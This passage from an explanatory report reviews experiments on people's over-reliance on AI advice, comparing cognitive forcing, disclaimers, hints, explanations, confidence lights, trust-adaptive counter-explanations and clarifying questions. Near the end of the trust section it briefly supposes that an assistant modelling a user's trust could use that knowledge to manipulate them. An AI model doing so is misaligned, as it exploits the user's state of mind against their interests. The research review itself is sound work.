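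*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was correct for three quarters of the meals. Some versions showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used cognitive forcing, such as a wait so that people could form their own idea first.

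| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. That drop offset most of the gain from resisting the AI's mistakes.

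Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that asked its customers which design they preferred would probably choose a worse one.

A gentler version of cognitive forcing leaves out part of the explanation, so people have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy thinking. However, *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

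### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to reduce over-reliance on language models. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or rewritten as a hint that gave the reasoning but not the answer.

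The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| As a hint | 58% | 37% |

Highlights and hints clearly reduced over-reliance. They also seem to have made people follow less of the right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. With the jars, hints left people to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and the share who moved at all towards helpful advice clearly fell, from 91% to 67%.

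The disclaimer had the best results on the logic questions and added little time, but it made no significant difference to appropriate reliance on the jar task. Each person answered only four questions, so they had little time to start ignoring it. Bo and colleagues modelled it on the notices in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which regular users may already have stopped reading.

None of the three remedies significantly improved people's final answers. All three made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Hints nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

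### When fewer wrong answers means a lower score

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. The person in the first section's worked example gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right alone. If they responded to advice as Bo and colleagues' participants did on the logic questions, hints would prevent 19 of every 100 possible switches from a right answer to a wrong one, but also 8 of every 100 possible switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

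With an AI that gets 80 questions right, only the person is right on 12 questions and only the AI is right on 32. With hints, the pair gets about 2.3 more of the 12 right but about 2.6 fewer of the 32, so it does slightly worse overall. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger AI.

| AI alone | Right answers saved by hints | Right answers lost | Pair without hints | Pair with hints |
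|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| 80 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| 95 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 83.4 | 80.9 |

The hints break even when the AI is right about 78% of the time. With the AI that is right 95% of the time, they are worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be the case for drug doses, but hardly for trivia questions.

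The calculation assumes that people respond to hints in the same way however good the AI is, which nobody has tested here. It also treats the 8-point loss as accurate, although that estimate is uncertain. If hints didn't lead people to lose any right answers, they would help at every level of AI accuracy. Still, as with Hossain and colleagues' permission prompts, frequent errors in the experiment make hints look better than they would in ordinary use.

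### Making answers cheaper to check

People could avoid this trade-off if they checked more answers instead of just accepting fewer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose whether to check, even if not consciously, by weighing the effort of checking or doing the task alone against the risk of accepting the answer.

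Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in ten and a mistake would cost its user £30. A check that always catches the mistake is then worth £3 on average. Many people would skip the check if it took half an hour, but would probably do it if a link took them straight to the sentence that settles the question. People also seem to need persuading to make an effort at all. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

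Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, where 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied just as much when the AI explained its answer as when it didn't. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for right answers, which fits the effect of rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

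This account could explain why giving people explanations has so often failed to reduce over-reliance. Explaining the answer to a reading question may take as much text as the passage itself, so checking the explanation would save no time. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations didn't reduce automation bias in a game and a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. The explanations did save time, so people may have used them to finish sooner rather than to check more carefully.

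Mazes are an unusually favourable test because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. A fluent legal argument can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and reading it quickly doesn't help someone who can't spot the flaw. People also need to know roughly how often the assistant errs to judge whether a check is worthwhile. The account therefore supports links to the exact passage, tests that run immediately and, perhaps, plans that a user can approve before an agent starts work. It doesn't support longer explanations in general.

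### Warning about particular answers

A warning can also save effort if it shows people which answers to check. Qazi and colleagues, who had found that AI training was not enough, tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a confidence rating and a coloured light for each case.

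Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the average set the colour of the signal. Under the trial's registration, the signal was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Only two of the three models were independent of ChatGPT, because GPT-5.1 was rating its own recommendations.

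Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the score covers all six cases, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from accepting good advice. It also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights.

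The signal fails when the models share an error. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and all three models rated a wrong recommendation 95%, the light would be orange. If they all rated it 100%, the light would be green. Averaging the ratings can also hide a disagreement. If two models rated a recommendation 100%, the light would turn red only if the third rated it below 55%. Using the lowest rating instead of the average would catch more disagreements but cause more false alarms.

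Shared errors were probably less likely in the trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers inserted the mistakes and none of the models had made them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material may well make the same ones. A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light, since Fregosi and colleagues' participants followed wrong advice more readily when it was labelled high-confidence. Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. Penda's clinicians left many unresolved until the clinics changed how they used and managed the tool.

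### Help that adapts to the user

A warning depends on the assistant's answer, but the assistant could also adapt to how much the reader trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high.

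Each lay person answered 30 science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 written cases, with advice from a simulated assistant. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the next piece of advice came with an explanation supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the advice came with a counter-explanation, such as a reason why a patient diagnosed with laryngitis might have tonsillitis instead.

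Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% at moments of low trust, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% at moments of high trust. The headline figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, is the best result at moments of low trust. Inappropriate reliance here is the share of right advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted.

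That total can improve while people's answers get worse, because it gives both shares equal weight no matter how often the AI is right. In the worked example, hints would lower the total from 90% to 79% with the 95% AI too, even though the pair would get 2.5 fewer answers right. But Srinivasan and Thomason's participants did become more accurate. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the total fell from 83.5% to 68.2% at moments of low or high trust, and the share of right final answers rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

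Explaining every answer worked less well, and supporting explanations on every case made the doctors less accurate. The timing of the help therefore seems to matter, but the delay that came with it may matter too, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking, shown for 10 seconds before the advice when trust was low, did not help.

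A real assistant would have to find out how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from records such as how often the AI had recently been right, but their estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.51 at best) and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would soon become tiresome. Unlike these participants, most users also don't learn straight away whether an answer was right.

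High trust may also be deserved, and if an assistant is nearly always right, its counter-explanations would mostly argue against correct answers. An assistant that chooses its arguments using information about a user's state of mind could also use that information to manipulate the user. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

### Clarifying questions

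Some features intended to improve answers can increase over-reliance. Assistants increasingly ask about a user's needs before they reply, which could help with the missing information that spoiled many conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect the people who answer them.

In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week and said they wanted to install it themselves might get a plan for self-installation with delivery in two weeks.

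| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions had roughly the opposite effect to cognitive forcing. People accepted more suggestions of every kind, finished sooner and were happier with the assistant. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly, but they felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

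People who answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept a reply containing an error when the error concerned a topic they had been asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other errors). They may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that matched their stated preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

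This isn't a good argument against clarifying questions, because Zheng and colleagues kept the number of errors the same in both groups. In practice, a question can prevent an error by bringing out a missing fact. Even without that benefit, the extra acceptance would do more good than harm if the assistant was usually right and accepting a wrong reply was as harmful as rejecting a right one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, separately from which preferences they have followed, and recheck the parts of a reply that they asked about.

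### Testing a remedy in the product

*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's guidance for product teams, which is to identify where users might over-rely, choose ways to reduce over-reliance, and test each remedy with users because remedies can backfire. The experiments support that last step. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer helped with logic questions but not with the jar task, so a result from one task may not hold for another, even with the same people.

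A useful test of a remedy would measure both over-reliance and under-reliance at a realistic error rate, and run long enough to show whether people start ignoring it. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, since they rose along with over-reliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

The team would also have to decide how much of its users' time the remedy is worth. A 10-second pause on each of 200 answers a day takes 33 minutes. Pausing only on the 20 answers where a mistake would do the most harm would take just over three minutes, if the product could identify them.
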